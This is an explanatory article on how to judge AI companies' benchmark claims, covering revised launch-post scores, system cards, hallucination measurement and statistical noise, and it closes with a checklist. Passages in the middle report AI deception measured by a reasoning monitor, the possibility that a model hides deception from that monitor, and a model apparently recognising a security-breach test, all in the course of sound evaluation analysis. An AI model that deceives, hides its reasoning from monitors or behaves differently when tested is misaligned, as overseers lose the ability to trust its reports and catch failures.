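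Another fair comparison would put both models in OpenAI's harness. intenex, a commenter on Hacker News, quoted an estimate from OpenAI's scorecard that Sol would then score "in the ballpark of ~30%". Astra's improvement is therefore very large in either harness, at about 55 points in the standard one and 70 in OpenAI's. The comparison with Anthropic is harder to judge. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level in a harness Nvidia built, but that harness may have been fitted more closely to the games than OpenAI's.

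None of this makes the 99.9% score false. ARC Prize regards the two harnesses as measuring different things. The standard one compares models under the same conditions, and the adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its maker built for it. A developer who uses OpenAI's interface can also switch on those features, and may find the higher score more relevant. ARC Prize will now publish both scores, with labels.

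### Scores that changed after publication

OpenAI published the Astra post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, then withdrew it. The company would not disclose its reasons but said they had nothing to do with the benchmark scores. Most readers could open the post by about 5 p.m. Forlini compared archived copies and found that several scores had changed in the meantime, and some of them changed again later. The table adds the figures from a later version of the post.

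| Score | Published values, in order |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% → 2% → 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 12.2% → 9.4% → 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% → 78% → 83% → 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% → 80.5% → 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 5.5% → 11.5% → 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% → 58.1% |
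| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% → 56.4% |

The change on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, favored Astra the most. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Fable 5.1 doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6 just as the post became widely available. OpenAI later restored the original figure, so by its own account many launch-day readers saw a score for Fable that was almost ten points too low.

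OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. It also said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Noise could explain the change in Astra's hallucination rate, which halved but moved by only 2.2 points. It is a less convincing explanation for the drop in Fable's math score. Most of the published FrontierMath percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 41, so the drop may have been only four problems, and a rerun could perhaps produce a difference that size. But Forlini writes that scores for other companies' models usually come from published leaderboards, which noise in OpenAI's own runs would not affect.

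Several of the changes did not help Astra. Both Claude models gained on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, and kept their gains. Sol's hallucination rate improved along with Astra's. Sol also scored higher on ExploitBench, where models try to turn software flaws into working attacks, which made Astra's improvement look smaller. A company that only wanted to flatter its new model would presumably not have changed those scores.

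OpenAI's explanations of Sol's ExploitBench score are hard to reconcile. It told Fortune that it might go back to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. In the later version of the post, OpenAI lists 5.5% again but calls it, in a footnote, an artifact of a turn limit that real customers would not face. By that reasoning, 11.5% is more realistic. Astra's 39.0% is seven times Sol's lower score but only 3.4 times the higher one. The test has just 20 software flaws, so the disputed six points amount to little more than one flaw.

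The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the published version gave 99.9%. These are the adapter's results at maximum and at high effort, so OpenAI probably just replaced one with the other. This fits its stated policy of reporting the best score at any effort level, which turns noise into a small advantage. If six settings are equally good and random variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of the six will on average be about 1.3 points too high. Anthropic similarly reported the better of Opus 4.1's results with and without extended thinking.

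Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, suspect "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes because, he said, the model version, its settings, the harness and the grading are typically all still changing in the last days before a launch. But he wants companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. Anthropic did roughly that in its changelog for the Sonnet 5 chart. OpenAI added a note about Sol's ExploitBench score but did not disclose the other changes, which a reporter found using archived copies of the page.

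## Reading evaluation reports instead of announcements

A company usually publishes a system card at about the same time as a launch post, and the card contains much of what the post leaves out. Reading the card is easier than searching archived copies of the post for changes, which few readers will do.

### Starting with the system card

Mowshowitz normally reads the card first, as he did for GPT-5. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he calls a review of the card the "traditional first post" on a new model and leaves the model's abilities for the following week. The card was 319 pages long, and he skipped what had hardly changed since earlier models. He followed the same order in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) covers what was new in the card, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), published five days later, discusses the benchmarks and his own use of the model.

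By reading the system card, Mowshowitz can check whether an announcement goes beyond the evidence. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on OpenAI's forum, has the heading "The most intelligent and aligned model in the world". In the system card, OpenAI says only that Astra is more aligned than its own previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the evidence is a simulation of coding work by OpenAI's staff, in which Astra set off about half as many serious warnings as Sol. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI could not have run such tests on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, so OpenAI had no basis for ranking Astra above that model.

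The card also explains some of Astra's most impressive scores. Astra got 100% on the original ExploitBench, but OpenAI warns that the model may have learned about those software flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published one and used that. On OpenAI's newer version, which contains only flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, Astra still did much better than Sol. In some biology tests, OpenAI counts a refusal as a success to estimate an upper limit on what the model could do. Astra refuses more often than earlier models, and OpenAI attributes some of Astra's largest gains mostly to these refusals.

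Mowshowitz treats even well-documented company scores as provisional. When GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost the same, he told readers to be "somewhat cautious until you get third party verification". In *Claude Opus 4.8 Capabilities and Reactions* (2026), he argues that a few benchmarks will mislead, but dozens from different sources start to form a pattern when read alongside the system card and users' reactions.

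Opus 4.8 is a good test of this advice. Anthropic's own figures mostly rose, for example from 64.3% to 69.2% on the coding test SWE-bench Pro. But Andon Labs, which has models run a simulated vending machine business, found that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7. It negotiated badly, fell for scam suppliers far more often and in one run paid over $9,000 for a "membership". Anyone who wanted a model to deal with suppliers would have learned more from this one result than from Anthropic's long table. The drawback is that few customers will read hundreds of pages and collect dozens of outside results.

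### Small gaps and private tests

Chan's advice takes less time to follow. He would ignore differences of less than 1% on a benchmark, especially if all the models already do well, though he accepts large gaps as evidence. Small differences can be noise, although MMLU has about 16,000 questions, so a score near 87% has a standard error of only about 0.3 points. Even a real gap of less than 1% doesn't matter, because benchmark scores are too loosely related to usefulness. Chan mentions InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose training to follow instructions lowered its benchmark scores even though people preferred its answers.

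He also tells readers to ask exactly what the evidence supports. In his experience, specific claims about scores are almost always correct, but the headline conclusions are often misleading.

Ideally, readers would test a model on their own tasks. Chan suggests keeping a set of problems that current models can't help with and trying them on each new release. This works, but it can easily exaggerate progress. Suppose a model solves each of 40 problems half the time. On a single try it fails about 20, and those go into the set. A new model that is no better will solve about ten of them and appear much better. The remedy is to try each problem several times and rerun the old model alongside the new one.

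### GPT-5's hallucination rate

In its launch post, OpenAI said that GPT-5 with thinking hallucinated, or stated false things as fact, about one-sixth as often as o3 on two public sets of open-ended questions. The LongFact questions call for detailed answers about objects or concepts, and the FActScore questions call for biographies of notable people. According to the system card, o3 graded the answers. One copy listed every factual claim in an answer, and another looked the claims up on the web, ten at a time, and marked each as true, false or unsure.

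The card also gives results for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, where the improvement was much smaller. The first three rows below come from an OpenAI chart, and the last from the card.

| Test | What the rate measures | o3 | GPT-5 with thinking | o3 ÷ GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | Wrong claims, with web search | 4.5% | 0.7% | 6.4 |
| LongFact, objects | Wrong claims, with web search | 5.1% | 0.8% | 6.4 |
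| FActScore | Wrong claims, with web search | 5.7% | 1.0% | 5.7 |
| SimpleQA | Wrong answers, without web search | 46% | 40% | 1.15 |

Both results can be true because the tests give the model different amounts of choice about which facts to state. A model writing a biography can leave out a date it is unsure of. A SimpleQA question is about one particular fact, so the model has to recall it, guess or decline to answer. OpenAI also found over five times fewer errors on the open-ended questions with search turned off, so web search is not the main explanation. OpenAI says it concentrated on open-ended questions in its work on hallucinations, so a larger gain there is to be expected.

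GPT-5's small gain over o3 on SimpleQA came mostly from guessing a little less, since its accuracy was barely higher. o3 answered 54% of the questions correctly and 46% incorrectly, which adds up to 100%. GPT-5 answered 55% correctly and 40% incorrectly, so it presumably declined to answer the other 5%.

GPT-5's mini version answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, while its predecessor, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. A chart showing only accuracy would make the newer model look slightly worse. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that standard tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

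The sixfold claim is therefore fair, but it only applies to long answers on open-ended questions. Another claim in the launch post was less precise. TechInformed's *OpenAI launches GPT-5* quotes OpenAI as saying that, on typical ChatGPT prompts with web search, GPT-5's responses were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. The card reports a 78% reduction, but only in responses with at least one *major* error. The share of claims with any error fell by 65%.

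### GPT-5's deception rate

OpenAI reports that deception fell from 4.8% of o3's responses to 2.1% of GPT-5's. These figures are for conversations representative of ordinary use, whereas the mislabeled launch slide showed results on impossible coding tasks. An automated monitor read the models' written reasoning and flagged responses that misrepresented what the model had thought or done.

OpenAI estimated that 81% of the responses the monitor flagged were deceptive (its precision) and that the monitor flagged 84% of all deceptive responses (its recall). Mowshowitz wrote that he did not much trust a measured rate of 2.1% from a monitor with such low precision.

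If both estimates hold for real conversations, correcting for them changes little:

true rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ recall

Correcting for the monitor's false alarms and missed cases gives deception rates of 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for GPT-5, close to the reported rates because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. But OpenAI measured precision on an internal set of examples, and precision depends on how common deception is. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest responses in ordinary use, nearly half of GPT-5's flags are false alarms and its true rate is about 1.3%, while o3's is still about 4.6%. Mowshowitz is right that GPT-5's reported 2.1% is uncertain, but more false alarms would mean that deception had fallen further than OpenAI reported.

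Missed cases are a bigger worry. A model that kept its deception out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch, and OpenAI gives only one recall figure, rather than one for each model. Recall on GPT-5 would have to be as low as 37% for its true deception rate to match o3's. That would be a very large drop, and outside evidence also points to an improvement. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found deceptive actions in about 4% of GPT-5's runs and 8% of o3's, in situations designed to provoke them.

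Mowshowitz objected more broadly that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to admit failure on the same kinds of impossible task it then used as tests, so the model may have learned to be honest only in those situations. The objection is strong for the coding result on the launch slide but weaker for the fall from 4.8% to 2.1%, which covers a wide range of ordinary conversations.

### What outside tests add

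Soon after the GPT-5 launch, Epoch AI published its own results on SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.1 scored 63% and GPT-5 scored 59%, which reversed the order in OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements. Epoch had no model to promote, so its result was a good reason to doubt OpenAI's claim of a new state of the art.

Epoch's evaluation did not show that Opus was better than GPT-5. Epoch ran GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, while OpenAI's 74.9% came from high effort. Mowshowitz estimated that high effort would raise GPT-5's score in Epoch's test to about 61%. The four-point gap Epoch found is also only about 1.3 times its standard error if we treat the two samples as independent. Both models scored more than ten points lower than in their makers' tests, so Epoch's setup may have held them back, possibly by different amounts.

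The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 produced a similar disagreement. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that day that Astra appeared to beat Anthropic's Fable models on most of the benchmarks OpenAI reported. But he also quoted Artificial Analysis, which scored Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's previous model and 5 points below Fable 5.1. On Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents, Astra matched the older Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task. Customers could reasonably choose either company's model, depending on whether they cared more about the general index or the price of coding.

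Outside testers' results also depend on how a company serves its model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when an older Claude model answered questions that Fable 5's safeguards had flagged, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. A tester who didn't check that log could credit Fable 5 with the older model's answers.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about new models, thinks benchmark differences are no longer very informative and that experience of using the models matters more. This fits Mowshowitz's account of Fable 5.2, which he finds not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and he prefers Opus for editing. But he says Fable's large gain on one benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, is enough to show that it can do previously impossible tasks. Personal experience is unreliable too, since people often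 judge a whole model by a few conversations. Lambert's view is therefore most convincing for models with similar scores.

### The limits of system cards

Companies write their own system cards and decide how much to explain. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, the Stanford researchers, told Forlini that Astra's card gives "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination test, not even the number of items. Willison had made a similar complaint about the card for GPT-5.1.

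Knowing the number of test items would help readers judge why Astra's published hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2% and then rose back to 4.2%. With 200 items, a rate of 4.2% has a standard error of 1.4 points, so noise could explain the change. With 5,000 items, the standard error is 0.3 points, so noise probably doesn't explain it.

A company also chooses how to analyze its results statistically. Chan describes a study in which OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon. Experts with access to GPT-4 did better at all five stages, and adding the stages together gave a statistically significant effect. OpenAI instead treated the stages as five separate tests, set a significance threshold five times stricter for each, and reported no significant effect. This correction is normal when a study tests several unrelated hypotheses, but Chan argues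 that the stages were parts of a single task.

Even a correct number can be hard to interpret. In tests that tempted models to break into surrounding security systems, Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI presented this as evidence of better alignment, while Mowshowitz suspects that Astra recognized the trap. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

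Cards can change in less visible ways. In August 2025, Mowshowitz quoted the GPT-5 card as reporting more than 9,000 hours of work by outside testers. The card on OpenAI's website now reports more than 5,000.

### A checklist for launch claims

1. Find the claim in the system card and compare the wording. In GPT-5's case, "a factual error" turned out to mean a major one.
2. Check what the percentage counts, such as claims, answers or attempts, and whether the model could search the web.
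3. Look for another test of the same ability in the card, as SimpleQA was for hallucinations.
4. Check that the compared models are current versions and took the test with similar effort, tools and numbers of attempts.
5. Compare the gap with the noise. If the company doesn't give the number of items, treat a small gap as a tie.
6. Wait for outside results, and check their settings as well.
7. Try the old and new models on the same real tasks, several times each.
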